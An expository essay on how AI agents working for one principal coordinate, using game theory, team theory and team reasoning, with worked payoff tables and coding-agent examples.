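# How AI agents serving one principal coordinate: joint intention and best-response reasoning

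## Why agents with the same principal still have to coordinate

Separate agents coordinate when they choose actions that fit together. Drivers do this by keeping to the same side of the road, and two colleagues do it by dividing a job so that neither repeats the other's work. Game theorists have studied which combinations of actions are stable, meaning that no one gains by changing only their own action. Philosophers of action have asked what it takes for several people to intend something together, and computer scientists drew on both fields when they began building teams of robots and programs. The problem now arises in ordinary software work, because commercial coding tools can start several AI agents at once to work for one customer.

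An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. A *language-model agent* is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, memory and instructions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent's work as a loop: the model plans, acts through the software around it, observes the outcome and starts again. Many *copies* of the same model can run at once. Each copy runs separately and has its own context, which is the text it works from: its instructions, the files it has opened and its own earlier output. Two copies may start with the same context, but they know different things as soon as they open different files.

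### Two coding agents in one repository

A developer wants her shop's website to search customer records. She starts two copies of a coding model on the same repository, the folder that holds the site's code and its history. Agent A will write the function that looks customers up, and agent B will write the page that calls the function and displays the result. Each works on its own branch, a private version of the code, and the developer will merge the two branches at the end. Her instructions don't specify whether A's function should return the records as a list or as a dictionary, which files each record under a key. Either would work if both agents used it, though a dictionary would be better because the page could go straight to the customer it needs. But if A returns a list and B has written the page for a dictionary, the search won't work at all.

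Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, use this kind of mismatch to illustrate how two edits can merge cleanly and still fail to run together. (Their two requests come from different developers, whereas the shop's developer wants both halves herself.) Checking the agents one at a time would not expose the fault, because each agent's work looks correct on its own branch and the breakage appears only when someone integrates the branches (*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, 2026). The developer could have prevented it by adding one sentence to both sets of instructions or by having a planning agent cut the task into compatible pieces. But these fixes cover only the choices that she or the planner foresees, and a real feature involves many more, down to names, units and error messages.

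*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such pairs fail. The study gave two agents one feature each to build in the same open-source code, let them message each other, and counted a success only when the merged code passed the tests for both features. Agents running GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features alone. The conference version adds two results that narrow down the cause. Pairs of human developers solved nine tasks in ten under constraints where the agents solved three in ten, so the overhead of splitting the work does not explain the failures. On tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models still failed as a pair about half the time.

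The gap persists with newer models. On tasks that needed a common interface, Mediratta and colleagues report that one Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded 86% of the time, while two agents unaware of each other succeeded 57% of the time. Those two agents worked for separate developers. A team with one principal and a message channel might lose less, though in the same experiments adding a channel recovered only a small part of the loss.

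### What a shared goal leaves open

The example can be written compactly as a game, which lists the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of actions. In a *common-payoff game*, all players receive the same payoff. *Game Theory Course*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, notes that one number per cell of the payoff table is therefore enough. This is the natural model of two agents who serve one principal faithfully, with each number representing what the result is worth to her.

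A *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff given a belief about what the others will do. Suppose agent A believes B will take action y with probability p(y), and let u(x, y) be their common payoff when A does x and B does y. A's best response is the x that maximizes the sum of p(y) × u(x, y) over all of B's actions y. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only its own action. For two players, (x, y) is an equilibrium when A cannot raise u(x, y) by changing only x and B cannot raise it by changing only y.

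In a *Hi-Lo game* the players score only by matching, and one match is better for everyone than the other. If High stands for the dictionary and Low for the list, the developer's case might look like this:

| | B plays High | B plays Low |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays High** | 10 | 0 |
| **A plays Low** | 0 | 1 |

(High, High) and (Low, Low) are both Nash equilibria. If one agent switches alone, the payoff falls from 10 to 0 in the first and from 1 to 0 in the second. An agent that is sure its partner will use a list therefore serves the developer best by using a list too, even though both agents would prefer (High, High).

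The agents in this table have no conflict of interest, because their common goal ranks the four combinations and puts (High, High) first. But A chooses only the row and B only the column, and which row is better for A depends on B's column. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) poses the general question of how players who choose independently end up at the same equilibrium. Most people find High obvious, but it is hard to say which rule of reasoning makes it so. Those who rely on best responses answer differently from those who favour *team reasoning*, in which each player asks "what should we do?", finds the best combination and does its part in it.

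### Ties, private information and identical agents

Hi-Lo has a single best cell, but many coordination problems have several, so agents can agree completely about what is good and still not know which cell to choose. Jackson and colleagues give the textbook case of two drivers who each choose left or right, scoring 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) contains a larger version, a one-shot game with eleven cells that all score the maximum of 1.0. Reasoning about how to play without communication, the model DeepSeek V3.2 chose action 6 because it is the midpoint of a run of good cells from 2 to 10. That is a sensible guess, but it works only if the partner finds the same cell conspicuous. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* models conspicuousness as a score that players give to each equilibrium. A unique focal point, an equilibrium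 that stands out above the rest, is guaranteed only under strong assumptions, including that the players score equilibria in the same way and break ties by the same convention.

Agents with one principal may also know different things. Suppose that A, while reading the customer data, finds two people filed under the same key. A dictionary would silently drop one of them, so the list is now the better choice, but B doesn't know this and still reasons from the old payoff table. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case inside one company. A contractor asks the company's assistant for a trip to Sydney, and the assistant passes the request to a booking agent in a plain sentence that leaves out the departure airport and the cabin class. Although both agents are trying to get the contractor to Sydney, the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as is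 usually the case, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

Being alike can help two copies match in Hi-Lo, but it hinders them when a task calls for different roles. If the developer had told both agents simply to "add search", each might sensibly have begun with the lookup function, leaving her with two lookup functions and no page. A rule such as "do the most important part first" does not help, because both copies would pick the same part. They need something that differs between them, such as a name, a random draw or a record of who has claimed what. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) reports that with a shared log of claims and edits, the share of work that merely repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to 0%, and useful output more than tripled. Sarkar built the logging software and ran the test, so the size of the effect deserves some caution.

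### Wanting the same result and achieving it together

When the search page breaks, the developer may wonder whether her agents were really trying to build what she asked for. That is a different question from whether they could act together on it, and the broken page alone does not tell her which one to ask. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), keep the two apart. A delegation game is a pair of games laid over the same actions. One records what each combination is worth to the agents who act, the other what it is worth to the principals who sent them. Sourbut and colleagues then define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

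| | For one agent | For the group |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment** | how closely the agent's preferences match its principal's | how closely the agents' preferences match one another's |
| **Capability** | how much of the payoff within its reach the agent obtains, given what the others do | how far the agents get from the worst Nash equilibrium towards the best achievable outcome |

The four measures are provably independent, meaning that for any combination of values, there is a game in which the measures take those values. Perfectly aligned and individually competent agents can therefore still do badly as a group.

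Their own example has two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 if it has the motorway to itself and 2 if it has the beachfront to itself. If both take the motorway they score 3 each, and if both take the beachfront they score nothing. Each car does best with the motorway to itself, which only one can have, so their interests conflict. If one company owns both cars and cares only about their total score, that conflict disappears. The total is 8 if the cars take different roads, 6 if both take the motorway, and 0 if both take the beachfront. The cars still have to coordinate on which one takes the beachfront, because the company is equally happy with either.

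Sourbut and colleagues assume one principal per agent and leave other arrangements to future work. Applying their measures to a single principal takes a small extension, in which every agent answers to the same preferences. If each agent shares the principal's preferences, the agents also share one another's. The converse does not hold, since agents may agree perfectly on something the principal never wanted. With a single principal, nobody has to decide whose interests weigh more, a problem that can keep even capable and well-aligned agents with separate principals from reaching the highest total welfare.

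A single principal does not guarantee a common payoff either. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents inside one organisation can each pursue an objective that is reasonable for that agent but produce a worse result overall. If the developer rewards A for finishing quickly and B for a page without errors, the two agents have different payoffs. The common-payoff game describes the favourable case, in which she gives both agents the same payoff.

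Even in the favourable case the loss can be large. Take (Low, Low) in the Hi-Lo table. The agents want exactly what the developer wants, so both kinds of alignment stand at 1. Each has made the best response to the other, so individual capability is 1 as well. Counting only equilibria in which nobody randomises, the worst pays 1 and the best outcome pays 10. The agents are at the worst, which puts their collective capability at 0. Sourbut and colleagues derive an upper limit on what principals can lose, and with perfect alignment and no individual errors it reduces to

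loss ≤ (1 − collective capability) × (best outcome − worst equilibrium).

Here that is 1 × (10 − 1) = 9, which is exactly what the developer forgoes, and the entire loss comes from the agents' failure to act together.

The measures work less well when the agents' choices do not match. If A returns a dictionary and B writes for a list, both earn 0. Given what the other did, A would have earned 1 with a list and B would have earned 10 with a dictionary, so each got the least it could and scores 0 for individual capability. But A may have had good reason to expect B to write for a dictionary. The score judges an action against what the partner did, whereas a best response, as defined above, depends on what the agent believes its partner will do, so the score cannot distinguish a bad guess from bad reasoning. *CooperBench* has a similar limitation. A model builds both features more often alone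 than in a pair, which suggests trouble with acting together rather than unwillingness, but *CooperBench* did not measure the agents' preferences.

### Two procedures for choosing an action

An agent that reasons by best response predicts what its teammates will do and picks the best action given that prediction. Alternatively, the agents can find, infer or commit to a plan for the whole group, and each does its part. In the most demanding version of this approach, they hold a *joint intention*, a shared commitment to do something together. Each agent believes the others hold this commitment too, and is obliged not to drop out without telling them.

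The two procedures often recommend the same action. If A and B have agreed on a dictionary and A expects B to keep to it, A returns a dictionary under either procedure. The recommendations can differ when A expects B to depart from the plan. Suppose A looks at B's half-finished page after the agreement and sees code written for a list. If A is convinced that B will finish it that way, the best response is to switch to a list, which earns 1 instead of 0. An agent committed to the plan would keep the dictionary and tell B about the discrepancy, which earns 10 if B reads the message in time and 0 if it does not. The developer's preference between these depends on things the payoff table leaves out, such as whether B made a slip or changed course for a reason, and how long remains before the merge.

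## Choosing the best response to one's teammates

An agent that chooses by best response forms a belief about its teammates, computes the expected common payoff of each of its own actions, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. It revises the belief when it sees what the teammates did. The agent predicts its teammates' behavior much as it would predict any other part of its environment, and none of these steps involves a plan for the group.

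A simple source for this belief is a record of the partner's past behaviour. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, used *fictitious play*, in which each agent counts how often its partner has taken each action and treats the relative frequencies as probabilities. If B has used a dictionary in 8 of 10 earlier tasks, A expects one this time with probability 0.8. In the Hi-Lo table, where two dictionaries score 10 and two lists score 1, A's expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8 for a dictionary and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for a list. A therefore returns a dictionary, then adds B's choice to the count.

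### Why the improvements stop

Suppose two agents start from some combination of actions and take turns. On its turn, each agent switches to its best response to the other's current action, or stays put if no switch would raise its payoff. Game theorists call this process *best-response dynamics*. When the players' payoffs conflict, it can cycle forever, because a switch that helps one player may hurt the other, who then switches too. If the agents share a payoff, though, every switch moves them to a cell of the payoff table with a higher value, so they can never return to an earlier cell. Since the table is finite, the switching must end, and it ends at a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by switching alone.

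The best cell in the table is always one of these stopping points, since no switch can improve on it. But the agents will also stop at any other cell that is the highest in both its row and its column, even if it is much worse than the best cell.

Taking turns matters here because if A plays High, B plays Low, and both switch at once, they end up at Low and High and still score 0. Two copies following the same rule at the same pace could keep swapping indefinitely unless something such as a random delay lets one move first.

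### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's *climbing game* has an inferior stopping point of this kind, and agents who reason sensibly go directly to it. To illustrate the game's payoffs, suppose the shop's site from the earlier example already has a basic search, and the developer asks her two agents to improve it. Each agent can rewrite its half for a new search engine, patch its existing half, or leave it alone.

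| | B rewrites | B patches | B leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A rewrites** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A patches** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **A leaves** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The search works best if both halves are rewritten. Combining a rewritten half with a patched one corrupts the customer records, which carries a penalty of 30. A's patch helps a little even if B does nothing, but B's patch breaks the search without A's.

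If neither agent knows anything about the other, each might give the other's three actions equal probability. The expected payoffs are then the averages of the rows for A and of the columns for B:

| | Rewrite | Patch | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A expects** | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 |
| **B expects** | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 |

Both agents choose the third action, Leave, and the pair scores 5. Once A sees that B is leaving its half alone, A compares the scores its three actions would produce (0, 6 and 5) and switches to a patch, raising the score to 6. B then compares −30, 7 and 6 and also patches, raising the score to 7. They stay at 7, short of the 11 the developer wanted, because an agent that began a rewrite alone would lower the score to −30.

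Suppose A thinks B will rewrite with probability q and otherwise patch. Patching is A's best response until q reaches about 19%. Above that, A does best to leave its half alone, which guarantees it a payoff of 0. Rewriting becomes A's best response when q exceeds 30/41, or about 73%. B must be even more confident that A will rewrite, about 77% (36/47), because leaving its half alone still gives it a payoff of 6 whenever A patches. Each agent therefore needs strong evidence that the other will rewrite before it will rewrite itself, and neither gives the other any such evidence.

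Fictitious play follows the same path, but more slowly. If each agent knows the payoffs and begins with a count of one for every action, A switches to patching after about 23 rounds, but B needs about 150 more. By the time A switches, B has seen it leave its half alone many times, and it takes many rounds of patching to offset those observations. Claus and Boutilier observe more generally that beliefs based on a lot of experience take a lot of contrary experience to overturn.

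Claus and Boutilier's own agents had a harder task, because they also had to discover the payoffs. They used a simple form of *Q-learning*, in which an agent estimates each action's payoff and moves the estimate part of the way towards each new payoff it receives. Some agents kept estimates only for their own actions, as if they were alone. Others kept an estimate for every cell of the table and combined it with counts of the partner's behaviour. Claus and Boutilier prove that both kinds settle at an equilibrium if they keep trying every action, but less and less often. They do not guarantee that it will be the best equilibrium, and they warn that the result may have little practical value in complicated games.

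The agents that learned the whole table did only slightly better than the others. They knew where the best cell was, but they still chose each action by its expected payoff given the partner's likely behaviour. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about later systems, in which a component that sees both agents' actions evaluates them during training. In the climbing game, the agents cannot use this information effectively because each still chooses its action separately. Researchers call this problem a *shadowed equilibrium*. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game as a test and notes that many algorithms settle for safer outcomes to avoid the −30 penalty.

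### When optimism helps

A second game from the same work, the *penalty game*, has two best cells among its nine. In the version that *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) gives, each best cell gives a reward of 10 and a safe cell in the middle gives 2. If the two agents aim at different best cells, they receive a penalty k, which is zero or negative. The remaining cells give 0. An agent that considers its teammate's three actions equally likely expects (10 + k)/3 from aiming at a best cell and 2/3 from playing safe, so it plays safe whenever k is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that a penalty of −100 made convergence to the safe cell virtually certain.

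A single controller that chose both actions would not have this difficulty. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyzes another penalty game, in which such a controller gets 10 immediately while two independent learners converge on an equilibrium worth 4. It also notes that two agents can each choose part of an optimal combination and still do arbitrarily badly together if the parts come from different optimal combinations.

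Claus and Boutilier tried to help their agents by making them optimistic, so that each agent valued an action by the reward it would bring if the partner matched it perfectly. In the climbing game, this would lead both agents to choose rewriting immediately. In the penalty game, with a penalty of −10, optimistic agents did badly because they couldn't tell which best cell to match on. A version that also weighted each action by the estimated chance of a match reached a best cell every time. Claus and Boutilier describe these experiments as preliminary. They also acknowledge that an agent exploring this way must sometimes choose an action it expects to be worse for now, and so stop playing best responses for a while.

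### Why Low remains possible in Hi-Lo

Best-response reasoning cannot guarantee the better match even in Hi-Lo, which lacks the severe penalty that gives agents good reason to be careful in the climbing game. If B plays High with probability p, A's expected payoff is 10p from High and 1 − p from Low. High is therefore A's best response exactly when 10p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9%). Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, write the payoffs for matching on High and Low as a and b, which makes the threshold b/(a + b).

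This threshold is low enough that even an agent that is 90% sure its partner will play Low should play High, because a 10% chance of 10 is worth more than a 90% chance of 1. But if each agent is certain that its partner will play Low, because it thinks its partner is certain that it will play Low, then both play Low and score 1. Each has made the best response to a correct belief. Gold and Sugden conclude that no valid chain of reasoning leads from the players' rationality, and their common knowledge of it, to High. The expectation that everyone will play High is self-fulfilling, but so is the expectation that everyone will play Low. Yet in experiments the overwhelming majority of people choose High, even when the actions have neutral labels.

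An obvious reply is that A has no reason to expect Low either, so it should give B's two actions equal probability. High then has an expected payoff of 5 and Low 0.5, so A should play High. Gold and Colman (2018) reject this argument in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. If it were valid, B could follow it, foresee that A will play High, and play High with certainty, which contradicts the equal probabilities that A started from. Their objection applies to a belief that A derives purely from the structure of the game, but not to one based on evidence, such as ten earlier tasks in which B used a dictionary.

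### Team theory

In these games, both agents face the same payoff table, but in real organisations people with a common goal often see different parts of a problem. The economist Jacob Marschak introduced the *team problem* in 1955 as a model of cooperative decisions, according to *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces* (de Waal and van Schuppen, 2000). Each member makes its own observation and follows a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. A team strategy consists of one rule for each member, and its value is the expected common result.

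A team strategy is *person-by-person optimal*, or member-by-member optimal, if no member can improve the expected result by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. This is a Nash equilibrium in rules instead of single actions, and as with any Nash equilibrium, a poor strategy can meet the condition. Suppose one shop in ten has two customers filed under the same key, and only A can see this. In such a shop, two dictionaries are worth 0, while two lists are still worth 1. If both agents always use dictionaries, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A gains nothing by switching to a list when it finds the duplicate, because B cannot see the duplicate and still writes for a dictionary. If both agents always use lists, the payoff is only 1, but neither can improve on that alone, so this strategy is member-by-member optimal too.

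Roy Radner found conditions that rule out the inferior kind of stopping point. His theorem comes from *Team Decision Problems*, which he and Marschak circulated in 1955 and published in 1962. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) explains that the theorem applies when members choose quantities on a continuous scale and the cost is *convex* and continuously differentiable. A cost is convex if a choice halfway between two others never costs more than the average of the two, and differentiable if its graph has no creases. Under these and some technical conditions, a strategy is best for the whole team if no small change by any single member has a first-order effect on the expected cost. According to *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), Krainak and colleagues later relaxed one of the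 technical conditions, which had kept the theorem from covering some applications.

A small example shows why the smoothness matters. Suppose A chooses how many customer records the lookup function returns at once, x, and B chooses how many the page displays, y. The numbers should match, and 20 is ideal, so both agents try to minimize (x − y)² + (x − 20)². Both start at 10. A's best response is halfway between B's number and 20, so A moves to 15, and B matches it. A then moves to 17.5, B matches it again, and both numbers continue toward 20.

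Now let the cost be 3|x − y| + |x − 20|, where the bars mean the size of the difference. This cost is also convex, and it is again lowest when x and y are both 20. But if both agents are at 10 and A alone moves to 11, the cost falls by 1 because A is closer to 20 and rises by 3 because A no longer matches B. If B alone moves to 11, the cost also rises by 3. The agents therefore remain at 10, on the crease in the cost function where x equals y, although moving together to 20 would reduce the cost from 10 to 0.

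Many choices in software work are discrete, such as whether a function returns a list or a dictionary. De Waal and van Schuppen had a similar problem in mind, in which networked computers each decide whether to run a job locally or send it elsewhere. They show that the best whole-number solution may be arbitrarily far from the best continuous one, so rounding the continuous solution is not a reliable fix. For certain two-member problems, they offer a substitute for convexity that lets a team at a member-by-member optimum work out which direction to search for a better strategy. Outside such special classes, even checking that a team strategy is the best one is generally infeasible.

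### Reasoning about a partner's reasoning

An agent with no record of its partner can try to predict what the partner will do by imagining how the partner thinks. In *level-k reasoning*, a level-0 agent acts without considering anyone else, perhaps at random. A level-1 agent makes the best response to a level-0 partner, a level-2 agent to a level-1 partner, and so on.

In the climbing game with a level-0 agent that chooses at random, both agents leave their halves alone at level 1 and score 5. At level 2, A patches while B still leaves its half alone, and they score 6. From level 3 on, both patch and score 7. Reasoning at higher levels thus follows the same path as trial and error and stops at the same point. In Hi-Lo, the same random starting point leads to High at every level. But if the level-0 agent returns lists (Low) out of habit more than ten times in eleven, every higher level plays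 Low. The outcome therefore depends on what the level-0 agent is assumed to do, and level-k reasoning offers no way to check that assumption.

*Iterated Reasoning with Mutual Information in Cooperative and Byzantine Decentralized Teaming* (Konan, Seraj and Gombolay, 2022) introduces InfoPG, a method that builds best-response reasoning into teams of small neural networks, which predate today's language-model agents. Each agent makes a first guess at its action from what it observes and sends the guess to its neighbours. It then revises its guess in response to theirs, repeats this k times, and acts. The trained networks only approximate the underlying theory, in which each revision is a best response to the neighbours' previous guesses and the guesses reach an equilibrium when further rounds stop changing them.

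In Pistonball, one of the tests, a row of pistons moves up and down to roll a ball along. InfoPG earned an average team reward of 7.47. A method whose agents reasoned in levels but did not communicate earned 1.90, and one whose agents communicated but did not reason in levels earned 1.06. The comparison favours combining the two, but the methods also differ in other respects, and Konan and colleagues report InfoPG at whichever depth k worked best. More rounds of revision helped in Pistonball and in a game of cooperative walkers, but made little difference in a two-player version of Pong, where one round was enough to reach an equilibrium.

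Konan and colleagues also replaced the middle piston with one that moved at random throughout training, as a case of the *Byzantine generals problem*, in which a group must coordinate although at least one member is corrupt or unreliable. The basic version of InfoPG did much worse than before. It learns only from rewards of zero or more, so training can strengthen the tie between two agents' actions but cannot weaken it, even when the neighbour's guesses are useless. A second version, which performed best, compares each outcome with the average and weakens the tie when the outcome is worse. The random piston was a fairly mild test, though, because it did not try to mislead its neighbours. A teammate that sent plausible but false guesses might have been much harder to discount.

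### Rules for picking the best equilibrium

If best responses can stop at several equilibria, adding a rule that picks one is a natural remedy. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the *payoff-dominance principle*, under which rational players choose the equilibrium that is better for all of them than any other, if there is one. It selects High in Hi-Lo and the double rewrite in the climbing game. Gold and Colman object that the principle assumes what it should explain, and report that Harsanyi and Selten regarded it as a stopgap.

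Harsanyi later gave up the principle because of Robert Aumann's argument about the *Stag Hunt*. In Aumann's version, two hunters earn 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter earns 8 and the stag hunter nothing. A hunter who plans to hunt hares still prefers the other to hunt the stag, because he then earns 8 instead of 7. A hunter would therefore promise to hunt the stag whatever he planned to do, so the promise gives the other no information about his plans, and an agreement on the better equilibrium, where both hunt the stag, may not hold.

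This argument does not carry over to agents with a common payoff. An agent that intends to play Low wants its partner to play Low too, so it gains nothing by announcing High. In any common-payoff game, an agent cannot gain by misstating what it will do if its partner believes the announcement and best-responds to it. Aumann's doubt would apply again if the developer rewarded her agents separately, with rewards like the hunters'. Agents that share one payoff and can talk have good reason to trust an agreement. If they cannot talk, they need some other reason to expect High, and the principle gives them one only if they already know that their partners follow it.

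*Focal points* are a more psychological remedy. Thomas Schelling showed that people are good at coordinating on an option that stands out, as High does because it pays the most. Gold and Colman reply that noticing an option does not by itself give a player a reason to choose it. If A's reason is that B will choose the conspicuous option, and B's reason is that A will, each reason depends on the other. A can avoid this circularity with evidence that partners like B usually choose what stands out. In Hi-Lo, the evidence only has to raise A's probability that B will choose High above 1/11. The explanation then depends on a fact about the partners, which may hold for people who grew up in the same culture but not for two programs from different makers.

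A *convention* is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, such as driving on the left. It answers the charge of circularity better than payoff dominance does, because the expectation comes from past behaviour. But past behaviour can support a bad convention as firmly as a good one. A team that has always exchanged lists will keep doing so, with each agent making the best response to the others. Claus and Boutilier mention that a convention can also be imposed from outside, which the developer could do with a style guide that requires dictionaries. This is often sensible, though the developer then makes the choice and the agents only follow it.

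### Adapting to a partner without a plan

Best-response reasoning is most useful when the partner follows no common plan. If B always writes for lists, regardless of any agreement, an agent that insists on dictionaries scores 0 every time, while one that responds to B scores 1. A needs no extra principle for choosing an equilibrium, because its belief about what B will do comes from watching B.

An agent that responds to its partner can still have reason to keep to a plan after the first sign of trouble. If A finds list code on B's branch after they have agreed on a dictionary, it might estimate an 80% chance that B will finish with a list. The dictionary is still worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the list only 0.8, so A should keep to the agreement. A can also consider sending a message. If the message has more than a one-in-eleven chance of bringing B back to the dictionary, A should send it and carry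 on, as an agent committed to the plan would. In this game, a best-responding agent and a committed one act differently only when A is almost certain that B will not change.

How quickly A adapts depends on how it forms its beliefs. Under fictitious play, after 100 tasks in which B used dictionaries, A would continue using them until B had used lists more than 1,000 times, and the pair would score 0 on each of those tasks. Claus and Boutilier report that basing beliefs only on recent behaviour had considerable practical value in their early experiments. But a shorter memory does not solve another problem with learning from a partner who is also learning. Suppose A and B have exchanged lists for a hundred tasks, each because the other did. However far back A's record goes, it contains only lists, so A cannot tell from it whether B would have used a dictionary if A had done so first.

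## Team reasoning: choosing the best plan for the group

Two agents that have exchanged lists for a hundred tasks would both prefer dictionaries, but neither has a reason to switch alone. With team reasoning, each agent's question becomes "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what my partner will do?" The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the idea in the 1990s for games such as Hi-Lo. The philosopher Natalie Gold later worked with Sugden to set it out step by step.

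### From "we want" to "I should"

In the version that Gold and Sugden write from one member's point of view, agent A reasons as follows:

1. I am a member of the group consisting of A and B.
2. It is common knowledge in the group that each member identifies with it.
3. It is common knowledge that each member wants U, the group's payoff, to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge that one combination of actions gives a higher U than any other.
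5. Therefore, I should do my part in that combination.

A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if every member knows it, every member knows that the others know it, and so on. A member *identifies* with a group if it thinks of the group as a single agent with a single objective.

In Hi-Lo, the natural choice for U is the players' shared payoff. (High, High) gives 10 and every other combination gives 1 or 0, so A's part is High. B reasons the same way and also plays High. In the climbing game, the same reasoning leads both agents to choose the double rewrite, which is worth 11, whereas agents that improved their choices one at a time stopped at 7.

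A needs to know how B sees the problem and what B wants (premises 2 and 3), and can work out B's action from these without estimating how likely B is to play High.

Gold and Sugden defend the argument by comparing it with ordinary individual reasoning, such as "I want this outcome most, and this action produces it, so I should take this action." If that is valid, they argue, it should remain valid when "we" replaces "I". For a group with only one member, the two arguments are identical. But an agent can't use both arguments for the same decision, because the individual is the one choosing in the first and the group is the one choosing in the second.

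### Why sharing payoffs is not enough

It might seem that unselfish players would reach High without any new form of reasoning. Gold and Colman show why they would not. Suppose A gives weight λ to its own payoff and 1 − λ to B's, so that it values an outcome at

λ × (A's payoff) + (1 − λ) × (B's payoff).

In Hi-Lo, both players get the same payoff in every cell, so the total is the same whatever λ is. A complete egoist and a complete altruist face the same table, with the same two equilibria.

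Other social motives don't help either, as Gold and Sugden point out. The players' payoffs are always equal in Hi-Lo, so a dislike of inequality doesn't affect their choices. Players who like to return kindness have no reason to leave (Low, Low), because each is already doing as much for the other as it can, given the other's action.

Changing the payoffs can remove the conflict of interest in the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, but it doesn't ensure cooperation. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Gold and Sugden's example, the players earn 8 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 10 and the other player earns 0. If both players instead care only about their average payoff, joint cooperation is worth 8 to each of them, joint defection 6, and a mixed outcome 5.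 The new game is a variant of Hi-Lo, and a player who is sure that the other will defect should still defect.

### When a teammate may not reason as a team member

The premises require every member to know that the others see themselves as a team. Bacharach relaxed this requirement by supposing that each agent reasons as a team member only with some probability w. In Gold and Sugden's presentation, the agents who reason this way know the value of w and choose a *protocol*, a plan that assigns each agent an action to take if it turns out to be a team member.

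Team members don't have to know who the other members are. Gold and Sugden illustrate this with an underground organisation whose recruits take an oath and learn that everyone else in the organisation has taken the same one. Each recruit then knows what the other members have sworn, even those they have never met. An instruction file could give software agents the same kind of knowledge about their teammates if it stated that every teammate had the same file.

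Suppose an agent that doesn't reason as a team member plays Low, perhaps out of habit, and that the two agents' ways of reasoning are independent. Under the protocol "members play High", the pair earns 10 if both are members, which has probability w². It earns 1 if neither is, which has probability (1 − w)², and 0 if only one is. The expected payoff is therefore

10w² + (1 − w)².

Under "members play Low", the pair always earns 1. The first protocol is better when 11w² > 2w, that is, when w is above 2/11 (about 18%). This threshold is twice the 1/11 at which High becomes an individual best response.

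Between the two thresholds, the two kinds of reasoning can disagree. With w at 15%, the possible cases are:

| | Probability | Members play High | Members play Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both are members** | 2.25% | 10 | 1 |
| **Only one is a member** | 25.5% | 0 | 1 |
| **Neither is a member** | 72.25% | 1 | 1 |
| **Expected payoff** | | 0.95 | 1 |

If A is a member and expects other members to play High, its expected payoff is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 from High and 0.85 from Low, so High is its best response. The same is true for B if it is a member. Yet the pair would do better on average if members played Low.

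The two calculations count different cases. The table suits someone who must choose the protocol before knowing which agents will follow it, as the developer must when writing her instructions. A's calculation covers only the cases in which A is a member, so it leaves out those where B plays High and A doesn't. If A compared the two protocols after learning that it was a member, it would compare 10w with 1 and favour High whenever w was above 1/10. The 2/11 threshold therefore applies to a rule set in advance, and an agent that reconsiders the rule partway through might reject it.

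The confidence a team needs also depends on how much a mismatch lowers the payoff. Suppose that non-members in the climbing game patch their halves of the search, as best-responding agents end up doing. The protocol "members rewrite" then yields 11 if both agents are members, −30 if only one is, and 7 if neither is. It beats patching only when w is above about 95%.

When A knows for certain that B is not a member, the remaining members should, under Gold and Sugden's schema, choose whatever is best for the group given what the non-members will do. If A is the only member left, that choice is a best response.

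### What people do in Hi-Lo and similar games

Gold and Sugden describe an experiment in which Nicholas Bardsley gave 56 Dutch students two Hi-Lo games. High paid ten times as much as Low in one game and 10 to Low's 9 in the other. In each game, 54 of the 56 chose High. A best-responding player chooses High in the first game if they think their partner is at least 9% likely to choose it, and in the second if they think it at least 47% likely. A student who doubted their partner therefore had more reason to choose Low in the second game, yet High was just as popular. This is not yet evidence for team reasoning, because a student who thought the partner was choosing at random would also have picked High in both games, as the simplest level-k account predicts.

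*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) compares team reasoning with a different level-k account, in which people coordinate by relying on one another's unreflective inclinations. On that account, people's choices when they try to match should follow from what they would pick without thinking, or from what they expect others to pick. An earlier study by Mehta and others found an exception, in which people trying to match on a whole number tended to choose 1, even though 1 was not the most common answer among people who could name any number they liked.

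The 2010 study found further gaps of this kind, as Bardsley and Ule recount in *Focal Points Revisited* (2017). When people guessed what others would find striking, their most common answers differed from the most common choices in the matching games. But only one of the study's two experiments strongly supported team reasoning. The other supported the level-k account, which also did well in many individual games.

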